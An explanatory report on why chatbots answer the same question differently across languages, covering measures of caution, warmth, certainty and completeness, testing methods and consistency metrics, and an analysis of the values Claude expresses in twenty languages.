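# Why chatbots answer the same question differently in different languages, and what that means for fairness

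## What it means for a chatbot to answer differently in another language

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in dozens of languages using large language models, which companies train on large amounts of text to produce text. When two people ask the same question in two languages, the answers may differ in more than language. One may include more warnings, sound friendlier or more certain, or give more of the information the reader needs. Researchers use the term cross-lingual consistency for the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages. Most tests of it compare facts, but an answer can be factually correct and still fail the person who asked, as Baluta (2026) points out in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*.

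Suppose two parents write to a chatbot in the evening, each saying that their two-year-old daughter has a temperature of 39 °C and asking what to do. They write in different languages, and one receives Answer A while the other receives Answer B. Both answers below are invented, and are in English for convenience.

> Answer A (invented): 39 °C is definitely a fever. Most fevers at this age come from common infections and pass within four days. Give her plenty to drink. If she is distressed, give either paracetamol or ibuprofen, at the dose on the leaflet. Call a doctor if the fever lasts five days, if a rash appears or if her nappies stay nearly dry. Call an ambulance if she has a stiff neck, struggles to breathe or is hard to wake.

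> Answer B (invented): I'm so sorry, what a worrying evening. You are right to ask. 39 °C is probably a fever. It may come from a common infection and will perhaps pass within four days. I'd keep offering her drinks. Either paracetamol or ibuprofen might help if she is distressed. You are looking after her well, and I hope she feels better soon.

A parent whose child grew drowsy at midnight would be much better off with Answer A, even though Answer B says nothing false and doesn't contradict it. Someone who checked only the facts would pass both answers.

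### Four dimensions of difference

The two answers differ in caution, warmth, certainty and completeness, and each of these leaves signs in the text that a researcher can count.

| Dimension | Sign to count | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Warning signs that call for a professional | Six | None |
| Warmth | Phrases of sympathy, praise or good wishes | None | Four |
| Certainty | Strengtheners and hedges | One strengthener | Four hedges |
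| Completeness | Items present from a list of six that a parent needs | Four | Two |

Caution covers warnings, referrals to a professional, and refusals to answer. In the fever case, caution has a recognised medical purpose. Paul et al. (2021), in a guideline review for clinicians, advise telling parents about warning symptoms and how to get further help.

Warmth means encouragement, politeness, affirmation and expressed care for the user. Answer B opens and closes with it, while Answer A has none, though few parents would call Answer A rude.

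Hedges, such as "probably" or "might", lower the certainty that a statement expresses, and strengtheners, such as "definitely", raise it. Counts of these phrases are hard to compare across languages because speakers hedge by different means and to different degrees. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) summarises linguists' findings that Japanese speakers often soften claims with a small particle at the end of the sentence, English and French speakers tend to use modal verbs and adverbs, and German, Mandarin and Hindi speakers tend to use more strengtheners. Two answers in different languages may therefore contain the same number of hedges but not sound equally sure to their readers.

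An answer is complete if it contains the facts, conditions and steps its reader needs in order to act. Judging this requires a standard from outside the answers. The one in the table comes from Paul et al. and from *High temperature (fever) in children*, an advice page from the NHS, the British health service. Its six items are fluids, medicine for distress, the danger signs, whom to call, which children should not take ibuprofen (those with chickenpox, for instance), and the fact that a fever which falls after medicine does not prove that the child is well. Answer A lacks the last two, so it too is incomplete. The standard also depends on the question. If the parent had left out the child's age, a complete answer would have needed the rule for small babies, since the NHS tells parents to seek urgent advice for any baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more.

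These qualities do not always increase together, so a single quality score would hide differences between answers. Answer B is the warmer of the two but omits the most important step. A refusal ("I cannot give medical advice, please see a doctor") is as cautious as an answer can be but leaves the parent with almost nothing to do before morning. Caution and completeness partly overlap, since an answer that drops a necessary warning loses both, but an unnecessary warning adds only caution.

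Hedges and warnings are easy to confuse. A hedge such as "It may come from one of the common infections" expresses doubt about a claim, while a warning such as "Call an ambulance if she has a stiff neck" tells the parent what to do if something happens, without expressing doubt. Answer B has four hedges and no warnings. Some measures combine the two. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, grades answers for hedging from 1 (none) to 5 (so much that no clear position remains), and its definition of hedging includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. That is reasonable for a political argument, but on a question about fever, the same scale could give an answer a higher hedging score for stating plainly who should not take ibuprofen.

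Length is no guide to completeness either. Baluta gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts in six European languages. French answers were the longest, averaging 266 words, and German answers the shortest, averaging 205. On a prompt about emotional support, the answers in all six languages recommended professional help, but only the German ones gave the number of a crisis line, the one detail that a person in distress could use at once. This example comes from one prompt and one model.

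### How a chatbot comes to write as it does

A chatbot's manner comes from its training, which has two main stages that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text, cut into short chunks called tokens, until it can predict the likely next word from the words before it. The model can then continue a text, but it is not yet a good assistant.

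In post-training, the model writes several responses to one prompt, and human reviewers rate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use ratings like these to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. They then repeatedly adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. Anthropic, for example, also trains on prepared examples and a set of written principles.

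Reviewers judge whole answers, including their tone. If they tend to prefer answers that open with sympathy or end by recommending a doctor, the model will learn to do both more often. It is uncertain whether habits learned mainly from English ratings carry over intact to Thai or Swahili, and one proposed cause of the differences between languages is that they do not.

English dominates the material partly because so much of the web is in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented there. In December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to help correct this.

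But the models' training text seems to contain a larger share of English than the web does. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) collects figures that developers published for some older models, which put the English share at about 93% for GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates the share for newer models whose developers give no breakdown. Takase and Honda had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt, assuming that its output would mirror its training text, and used a program to identify the language of the passages. English made up 92% of the output of Llama 3.1, 75% for Gemma 3 and 73% for Qwen 3, a Chinese model whose remaining output was nearly all Chinese. In a sample of web text from Common Crawl, the English share was 43%.

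Those percentages are rough. Takase and Honda checked their method against the published figures for two sizes of Llama 2 and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the languages, not the size of each share. The broad result is still hard to dismiss, and Takase and Honda suggest a reason for it. In their comparison of models, scores in Japanese on general tasks such as mathematics rose with the total amount of training, whatever the language of the text, so a developer who wants high scores on such tests has little reason to gather more Japanese text. Knowledge of Japanese culture, however, improved only with training on Japanese text.

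The share of English in the training data of the leading commercial models is not public. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as multilingual, "with strong English coverage", but gives no percentage. It adds that OpenAI uses artificial text to fill gaps in languages where data are scarce. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also gives no percentages, but it names English, Chinese, French and Spanish among the larger languages and Basque, Breton and Korean among those with less text.

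Post-training data are also weighted towards English, though perhaps less heavily. One large public collection of votes, in which users of the website Chatbot Arena chose the better of two chatbot answers, spans 126 languages. According to *mR3* (2025), English accounts for 52% of it, followed by Polish at 10%, Russian at 7% and Chinese at 5%. Companies' private ratings may have a quite different mix. The English in post-training data also tends to be American. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public post-training datasets for words that differ between American and British usage. American forms were more common in every dataset and made up 76% of the occurrences overall, rising to 87% in the data that teach models which answers are safe. Spelling is only weak evidence of how a doctor would speak to a patient, but the count gives some idea of whose habits the data record.

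### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers call a language high-resource if there is a lot of text for training models in it, and low-resource if there is little. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of work on Nigerian languages, counts more than 90% of the world's roughly 7,170 languages as low-resource. Some of these are widely spoken, including Hausa and Yoruba, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

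The boundary between high-resource and low-resource languages is vague. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found limited agreement on what it means. Some use it to refer to the amount of digital text, others to the state of a language's documentation or the social position of its speakers. *ABAQUS* (2026) replaces the two categories with a continuous scale built from six kinds of resource. The two terms remain useful as shorthand, as long as they aren't used to predict where answers will differ. Scarce text may well help explain differences between answers in English and Yoruba, but it poorly explains the differences Baluta found between French and German, which are both high-resource languages.

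### Differences that come from chance

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same prompt in one language, which is called run-to-run variation. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so a second answer may differ as early as the first sentence. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words are chosen. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, warn that a high temperature can make a model look more erratic than it is, by making it use words it would normally be unlikely to produce.

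Chance alone can produce a pair like Answer A and Answer B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lists the danger signs of a fever in 70% of its answers in each of two languages, so language makes no difference. If a researcher collects one answer per language, the probability that only one of them has the list is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Two answers in the same language would differ just as often. A single striking pair of screenshots is therefore very weak evidence that language affects the answers. Researchers need repeated runs to find out whether answers differ more between languages than within each one. Baluta made three runs for each prompt in each language, which is better than one but still few.

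### Why users seldom notice

People normally read the answer in only one language. The parent who received Answer B can't compare it with Answer A, and nothing in the text shows that the danger signs are missing. A reader may notice a false statement because it seems odd or contradicts something a grandmother said, but an omission gives no such cue, and Answer B's kind tone may leave the parent satisfied. A bilingual user could ask in both languages, but few have a reason to, and those who did would be comparing just one of the chatbot's possible answers in each language.

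Researchers have also been slow to notice. Novikova and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of studies of consistency in language models deal with English. They also cite a count in which 73% of popular datasets for training these models were mainly or wholly in English.

### What the evidence has to settle

Even if repeated runs show a gap between two languages, the language itself may not be the cause. People who write in Hindi and people who write in Dutch live in different places and bring different problems to a chatbot, so their conversations would differ even if the model treated every language alike. Parallel prompts, which are versions of one question written to mean the same thing in several languages, remove much of this difficulty, but they use questions that a researcher wrote rather than ones users asked.

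A difference between answers may or may not cause harm. A parent who gets fewer kind words may lose nothing, but one who never hears about a stiff neck may wait too long to seek care. To show such harm, a study has to look at what readers understand and do, not only at what the chatbot wrote. Novikova and colleagues see the greatest danger from inconsistent answers in medicine, law and finance, where people act on what they read. They also allow that inconsistency can be useful, for instance when a model adapts to a user's situation.

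The hardest question is whether a difference is wrong. On the consistency view, a question should get the same answer in every language, while on the adaptation view, an answer should fit the culture and setting of the language. The fever case partly supports both views. A stiff neck is a danger sign in any language, and no custom justifies leaving it out. But the NHS page's advice to dial 999, translated word for word into German, would give a parent in Berlin the wrong number, because the emergency number there is 112.

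## How to test whether answers match across languages

To test whether language affects a chatbot's answers, a researcher has to change only the language of the question. Researchers usually give one model prompts with the same meaning in each language, repeat each prompt many times, score every answer by the same rule, and compare any gap between languages with the variation between repeated runs in the same language. A mistake at any of these steps can create a difference that looks like an effect of language.

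### Choosing and translating the questions

Questions with one right answer are easy to score, but they show less of a chatbot's caution or warmth than requests for advice do. *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task* (Karlgren, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 18 questions, many of them personal, including one from a lawyer whose husband wants her to be a housewife. Volunteers helped translate the set by hand, and it now exists in 15 languages.

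A test needs more questions to detect a smaller difference. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) compared two models in 23 languages. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a reliable difference between the models, but 300 Chinese prompts were not.

Most researchers write their questions in English and then translate them, often by machine. If they miss translation errors, they may blame the models for the wrong answers that result. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of such errors. One French item translated "Wrong" as "Faux", which turned a moral question into a factual one. A Danish item asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance, and a Slovene item replaced feet with metres, which made the calculation wrong. Translation errors were associated with a drop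 in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, even after accounting for faults in the English originals.

The standard way to check a translated prompt is to have a second translator put it back into English without seeing the original, and to have bilingual speakers compare the versions. Software can't yet replace these people. Thellmann and colleagues had professional linguists mark errors in 225 translated items, then gave the same items to several automatic checkers. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 0.55 for agreement with the linguists, where 1 is a perfect match, and its score ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language.

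Formality needs a separate check because a check of meaning won't catch differences in tone. Hindi, for example, has three words for "you", from the intimate *tū* to the respectful *āp*, and a prompt that uses the wrong one may get a stiffer or chattier answer than the English prompt did. One team in the project of Karlgren and colleagues rewrote English prompts in nine styles, including an aggressive one. When GPT-4.1 rated how closely each rewrite kept the original meaning, the aggressive rewrites averaged 5 out of 5.

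Even a perfect translation may not test the same thing in a different place. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint test in which government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union gave two models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewers were judging answers by the law in Canada, where that copyright had expired in 2016, so the model had no infringement to refuse.

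Kreutzer and colleagues recommend using prompts that speakers wrote in the target language. In one experiment, they translated 250 prompts into another language and back, then had GPT-4o choose between two models' answers. On a scale where 1 means winning every comparison, one model's lead over the other changed on average by 0.02 when Google Translate did the translating and by 0.14 when the language model Aya Expanse did. But their advice works better for comparing two models in one language than for comparing answers across two languages. Prompts written by Hindi speakers are more natural than translations, but they don't match the English prompts, so a difference between the answers could come from the questions.

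### Running the test

Companies update their chatbots often, so the researcher needs to record the exact model version and test both languages over the same days. The temperature, the length limit and any hidden instructions that precede the user's message should also stay the same. Those instructions are usually in English. A follow-up exercise by the institutes, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), translated them into the language of each task to see the effect. Every question should start a new conversation, as Karlgren and colleagues required, because earlier answers influence later ones.

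Then the researcher repeats each prompt. Vij and colleagues made three runs in English and two in Japanese. They judged the runs consistent enough to base their results on a single run per language, which they list as a limitation. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) collected far more, with 32 answers to each school mathematics problem in each language from a small open model. The answers agreed more within a language than across languages, even after training that improved both kinds of agreement.

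### Comparing the gap with chance

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher asks 100 health questions ten times each in English and ten times each in Hindi, and marks whether each answer says to see a doctor today. Two runs of a question in the same language get the same mark 91% of the time on average. An English run and a Hindi run get the same mark 78% of the time. The difference, 0.91 − 0.78 = 0.13, is the excess disagreement, the part that run-to-run variation cannot explain.

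This number has an exact meaning. For any one question, let p_E be the chance that an English answer gives the advice and p_H the chance that a Hindi answer does. Two English runs agree if both give the advice or both leave it out, which happens with probability p_E² + (1 − p_E)². The same expression with p_H holds for two Hindi runs. An English run and a Hindi run agree with probability p_E p_H + (1 − p_E)(1 − p_H). Subtracting the agreement across languages from the average agreement within them gives

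½[p_E² + (1 − p_E)² + p_H² + (1 − p_H)²] − [p_E p_H + (1 − p_E)(1 − p_H)] = (p_E − p_H)²

Suppose a piece of advice appears in 90% of a chatbot's English answers to a question and 50% of its Hindi answers. Two randomly chosen English answers will match on whether they include the advice 82% of the time, and two Hindi answers will match 50% of the time, for an average of 66%. An English answer and a Hindi answer will match 50% of the time. Agreement is therefore 0.16 higher within languages than across them, which is the square of the 0.4 gap between the English and Hindi rates.

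Over all 100 questions, 0.13 is the mean of (p_E − p_H)², and its square root, about 0.36, is the typical gap. An English speaker and a Hindi speaker who ask the same question may have chances of getting the advice that differ by about 36 percentage points. This root mean square gives large gaps extra weight. The plain average is at most 22 points, because the gap on a question can never exceed the rate at which answers in the two languages disagree. The larger gaps must therefore be concentrated in some of the questions. For example, these figures would arise if the advice appeared in 90% of English answers and 10% of Hindi answers to 20 of the questions, and in 96.5% of the answers in both languages to the other 80.

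Squaring p_E − p_H also removes its sign, which shows which language gives the advice more often. If English answers give it more often on all 20 of those questions, the signed average is 16 points. If English answers give it more often on ten and Hindi answers on the other ten, the signed average is zero, but the excess disagreement is still 0.13. Researchers need both figures to know whether speakers of one language are worse off. They also need a clinician to say which questions call for a doctor, since a patient who is told to see one unnecessarily loses a day.

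Agreement within a language must be calculated from pairs of different runs, because a run always agrees with itself. Ten runs per language are enough for an average over 100 questions, but too few to draw conclusions about a single question. If the true chance of a given answer were 50% in both languages, the observed gap on that question would typically be off by about 22 percentage points. To check that the overall excess isn't luck, the researcher can shuffle the language labels among the 20 answers to each question, recalculate the excess many times, and count how often it is at least 0.13. A study of many languages needs a stricter threshold, because ten languages make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about two of them would look different by chance.

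Repeating an identical prompt is a rather weak control, because a translation changes the wording as well as the language. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control by paraphrasing each question in English. They studied the written reasoning that six models gave with their answers in seven languages. In every comparison, the reasoning for two English versions of a question was more alike than the reasoning for an English version and its translation, so rewording alone does not account for the differences they found.

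### Scoring the answers

The worked example used one yes-or-no mark. Real answers have to be scored for several qualities, and Novikova and colleagues found no standard way to do this.

Counting is the easiest method. Baluta counted words, sentences and hedges, and also measured how many short sequences of letters each answer shared with the English one. Word counts are misleading because languages differ in how much they express in a single word. "In my house" is one word in Finnish, *talossani*, and written Chinese has no spaces between words. Shared letters mostly reflect spelling, so French will look closer to English than Hindi does, whatever the answers mean.

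Lists of hedging words fail in a similar way, because each language needs its own list and the lists won't be equally thorough. A Hindi list would include *shāyad* ("perhaps"), but *hogā* is harder to classify because it can mean either "will be" or "probably is". The researcher must either miss the hedges that use *hogā* or count plain statements about the future as doubt.

A researcher can check whether the scoring method itself creates differences between languages by having a professional translate a sample of answers, then scoring both versions. Since the content is the same, any difference in the scores comes from the method.

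A checklist of required facts is the best way to measure completeness. The scorer marks whether an answer contains each item, such as the six in the fever case, and the marks can be used directly in the calculation above. Checklists can also cover advice that has no right answer. For the lawyer's question, Karlgren and colleagues coded whether answers made suggestions such as the husband sharing the housework or the wife working part-time. But someone must decide whether "get help if she seems worse" counts as naming the danger signs, and a list that gives every item equal weight would treat drinks and a stiff neck as equally important. A checklist also misses harmful additions that the researcher didn't think to list.

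### Similarity scores

Many studies use software to compare whole answers instead. A program called a sentence encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists in any language. Treating two embeddings as vectors, the cosine of the angle between them measures their similarity and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

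Xing, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, built an early set of metrics on this idea and tried it on factual questions in 12 languages. Cross-lingual semantic consistency, or xSC, is the average similarity over all pairs of languages. With L languages, N questions, and e(i,s) as the embedding of the answer to question s in language i, it is

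xSC = 1/[L(L − 1)] × Σ C(i,j) over all i ≠ j, where C(i,j) = (1/N) × Σ cos(e(i,s), e(j,s)) over all s

For accuracy consistency, xAC, they scored each answer by its overlap in letters with the correct one, a measure called chrF. They then took the rank correlation (Spearman's) between two languages' lists of scores:

xAC = 1/[L(L − 1)] × Σ Spearman(acc(i), acc(j)) over all i ≠ j

Timeliness consistency, xTC, has the same form but uses questions whose answers change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. Each answer's score is its chrF overlap with the closest of several past and present answers, divided by that answer's rank, where the most recent has rank 1:

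xTC = 1/[L(L − 1)] × Σ Spearman(T(i), T(j)) over all i ≠ j, where T = chrF/rank

That is how their text describes it. Their printed equation divides by the highest possible rank instead, which would not penalise outdated answers. A harmonic mean combines the three:

xC = 3/(1/xSC + 1/xAC + 1/xTC)

GPT-3.5, the best of the models they tested, scored 0.706, 0.489 and 0.508, which gives an overall 0.552.

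These metrics have weaknesses that matter for fairness. xAC is a rank correlation, so it compares only how the questions rank by accuracy in each language. If a model's accuracy in Korean were exactly half its accuracy in English on every question, xAC for that pair would still be a perfect 1. The semantic score has a ceiling below 1. When Xing and colleagues tested it on the correct answers, which mean the same in all 12 languages, the score was only 0.849.

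Sun and colleagues deal with that ceiling by calibrating each pair of languages separately. They estimate a floor from unrelated sentences and a ceiling from sentences paired with their own translations, then rescale each similarity as (raw − floor)/(ceiling − floor). Suppose two language pairs both have a raw similarity of 0.70. If the first has a floor of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.90, its rescaled score is 0.71. If the second has a floor of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.75, its rescaled score is 0.89, so it rates as more consistent than the first despite the equal raw scores.

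Calibration doesn't fix the larger problem that a single score for a whole answer hides omissions. For example, two fever answers that differ only in the sentence about a stiff neck would probably score as nearly identical. Sun and colleagues took pairs in which both answers were correct and compared the written reasoning both as a whole and step by step. Similarity was 0.77 to 0.86 for whole answers but 0.50 to 0.63 step by step. Of the pairs in the top quarter for overall similarity, 52% to 67% fell outside the top quarter for step-by-step similarity. If the two measures were unrelated, the figure would be 75%, so overall similarity is a poor guide to the details. Bilingual readers who compared the texts without knowing the scores agreed with the step-by-step measure.

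More recent metrics often count matching answers instead of using embeddings. *MuBench* (2025) covers 61 languages and reports the share of questions on which a model picks the same option in two languages. With more than two languages, the result depends on how you count matches. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes soft consistency, the share of language pairs that match, from hard consistency, the share of questions on which every language matches. If each pair among three languages agrees on 80% of yes-or-no questions, all three agree on only 70%. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) found that consistency in tests of cultural knowledge fell sharply as the number of languages grew.

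A model that answers correctly in every language is also consistent, so a rise in consistency may only reflect better knowledge. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates consistency from correctness by grouping answer pairs by whether both answers, one or neither is correct, then comparing consistency within each group.

### Language models as judges

Because human raters are slow and expensive, many researchers now have a second language model grade the answers. A model judge can apply a checklist or rate warmth in dozens of languages within hours. But if it is stricter in some languages than in others, it will create false gaps. For example, if every answer in English and Hindi says to see a doctor, but the judge misses the advice in a fifth of the Hindi answers, the study would report a gap of 20 percentage points where none exists.

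In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether five models would judge equivalent answers the same way in 25 languages. All the answers were correct, so a reliable judge would have passed every one. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was about 0.3, and low-resource languages did worst.

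Kappa can understate a judge's consistency when nearly all its verdicts are the same. On a reading test, Aya Expanse passed 97% of the correct answers and had a kappa of only 0.30, but those figures imply that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 was much less consistent. It passed 79% with a kappa of 0.07, which implies that its verdicts on equivalent answers differed in almost a third of cases. These models are old now, and newer ones may be more consistent. Fu and Liu found no reliable benefit from larger models or multilingual training, though yes-or-no verdicts were usually more consistent than grades from 1 to 5, and asking the judge to explain itself helped a little. Taking a majority vote of three models was a good way to avoid relying on the worst of them, but it didn't always do better than the best one.

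A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge had its highest kappa, 0.55, on a test where only 56% of its verdicts were correct, and a kappa of 0.24 on another where 74% were correct. Human checks are therefore essential, and they give mixed results. In the institutes' joint test, the judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. They disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge accepted these answers, a mistake that would make it unreliable for measuring caution.

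*IndicSafe* (2026) got better results with GPT-4o as a judge of safety in South Asian languages. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers, and their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.64. Their guidelines mirrored the judge's instructions, which may have raised the agreement. Researchers can also word a judge's instructions to prevent bias. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the judge to apply the same criteria to Swahili as to English and not to penalise a text for being in another language. As the title indicates, a prompt that works for one judge may not work for another.

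Many studies that use a language model to judge answers never check its judgments, or check them only in languages where that is easy. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges outside English or across languages. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, and eight did not test it at all. One of the 23 used its judge in five languages but checked it against people only in English. The review also cites evidence that GPT-4 graded more generously than people did, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Such a bias would hide a real disadvantage for speakers of those languages.

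Sentiment tools, an older kind of automatic judge, label a text as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, which makes them an obvious candidate for measuring warmth. Ibrahim (2025), in *Generative AI*, ran one on six models' answers to ten questions in English and Arabic. The tool rated the English answers as more positive or mixed and the Arabic ones as more neutral. Bilingual readers' ratings showed much the same pattern on the three everyday topics but differed from the tool's on the seven sensitive ones. With only ten questions, the result is only a warning about using these tools on sensitive topics, where tone matters most.

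### Human raters and other causes of a gap

Researchers judge the other methods against native speakers' ratings, but these ratings have a problem that software avoids. The people who rate the Japanese answers are usually not the people who rate the Telugu ones, so a gap between languages may reflect a stricter team. The institutes' figures have this problem, since each institute rated between one and three languages, most of them with few reviewers. The 18.9% for Japanese may partly reflect the raters in Japan. Vij and colleagues examined cases where an English answer and its counterpart got different verdicts, and attributed more than 80% of them to real differences in content. However, they also saw annotators change their minds on a second look.

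Bilingual raters can compare two answers directly, but they may not react as a typical reader of either language would. A reasonable compromise is to have a separate team for each language rate most answers, and a few bilingual raters score a shared sample from both languages to check whether the teams are equally strict. Some answers will fit no category. In the joint test, models mixed languages in their answers in every language except English and French, and some Telugu answers made no sense, so the institutes added a "not applicable" label.

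Answers that seem to differ because of language may differ because of the user's location, which a chatbot may take from the internet connection or the account. A question in Hindi from Delhi differs from one in English from London in both language and location, and asking both questions from both cities separates the two effects. Web search can also affect the results, because a Hindi query may lead the chatbot to different pages, and its answer may lack a fact that those pages lacked. Testers can switch search off to measure the model alone or leave it on to measure what a user would get.

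Most researchers test chatbots through a programming interface, not the app or website that the public uses. The consumer product may add hidden instructions, a memory of earlier conversations or a search tool, and the company can change any of these without notice. Test prompts also differ from what users type. Many people write Hindi in Latin letters and mix in English words, while a test prompt is more likely to be in tidy Devanagari. A gap measured through the programming interface may therefore be larger or smaller than the one users encounter, and researchers can find out only by testing the product itself.

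No single design covers all of this, as the table shows.

| Study design | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per language | That a difference is possible | Whether language or chance caused it |
| Parallel prompts with repeated runs | How far the prompt's language changes one model's answers | Whether users meet the same gap, or suffer from it |
| The same, plus paraphrases in one language | Whether translation matters more than rewording | Why it matters |
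| Analysis of real conversations | What users of each language receive | Whether the cause is the language or the users' different requests |
| Experiment with readers | What people believe or do after reading an answer | How often a chatbot gives such an answer |
| Ratings by professionals | Whether an answer is safe and complete | Whether ordinary readers would understand and follow it |
| Audit of the consumer product | What a user gets at that place and time | Which part of the product causes a gap |

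## Values Claude expresses in real conversations in twenty languages

Tests with parallel prompts show how a chatbot answers questions that researchers wrote. Learning how it answers speakers of different languages in ordinary use requires analysing their conversations, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of those. In July 2026 Anthropic published such an analysis, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, based on 309,815 conversations on its consumer service, Claude.ai. Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards accuracy and challenge in English and Russian. Establishing that the language itself caused these differences is harder than observing them.

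### From 3,307 values to four axes

The study describes Claude's answers by the values they express. Here, a value, such as "encouragement" or "harm reduction", is a consideration that guides an answer and concerns what is good or desirable rather than what is true. Anthropic infers the values from the text of the answers and does not claim that Claude holds them as a person would.

The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), for which Claude read conversations from one week in February 2025 and named the values in its own side of each, using short English phrases. This produced 3,307 values, from "helpfulness" to "filial piety". Human reviewers checked a sample and found that the values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. For the 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. Huang and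 colleagues acknowledge that English keywords may underrepresent the perspectives of other cultures. Merging about ten values into one could make this worse.

The new conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news report *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Anthropic sampled equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai, which gave about 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language. Without equal sampling, a difference between models could have looked like a difference between languages, for instance if Hindi speakers used Sonnet more than English speakers did. The sample contains only subjective tasks, which have no single right answer, such as deciding whether to take a new job, so it probably excludes questions like a parent's about fever medicine.

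Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation, producing about 105 million marks. To find patterns in them, Anthropic used dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that replace many measurements with a few combined scores. Values that tend to appear together get weights of the same sign, and values that tend to exclude each other get opposite signs. Suppose "encouragement" and "positive framing" each count +1, and "accuracy" and "transparency" each count −1. An answer that expresses only the first two scores +2, while one that expresses only encouragement and accuracy scores 0. The real method calculates a weight for every value from the data, and most values have little effect on any one score.

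Anthropic also controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, because people may ask for different things in different languages. Suppose, for example, that 30% of Hindi conversations and 10% of English ones ask for comfort, and that in both languages Claude answers warmly in 80% of those conversations and 20% of the rest. Warm answers would then make up 38% of the Hindi conversations and 26% of the English ones, although Claude treats the two languages alike. Comparing only the requests for comfort in each language removes the gap.

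### Which languages lean which way

The analysis produced four axes, each running between two groups of values.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages that lean furthest | Spread between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic to deference, English to caution | Smaller |
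| Warmth–rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic to warmth, English and Russian to rigor | Larger |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English to depth, Arabic to brevity | Smaller |
| Candor–execution | Honesty, transparency | Results orientation, optimisation | Dutch to candor, Indonesian to execution | Larger |

English and Arabic fall on opposite sides of all four axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expressed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas or work. In English and Russian, it showed rigor by challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. In Dutch, it more readily admitted its own errors. Russian is close to English on rigor, and Dutch leans further towards candor than English does, so the pattern is not simply English against the rest.

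The caution axis is close to what this report means by caution, and candor partly concerns how much uncertainty an answer admits. Depth is different from completeness, because a nuanced answer about a custody dispute can still leave out the filing deadline.

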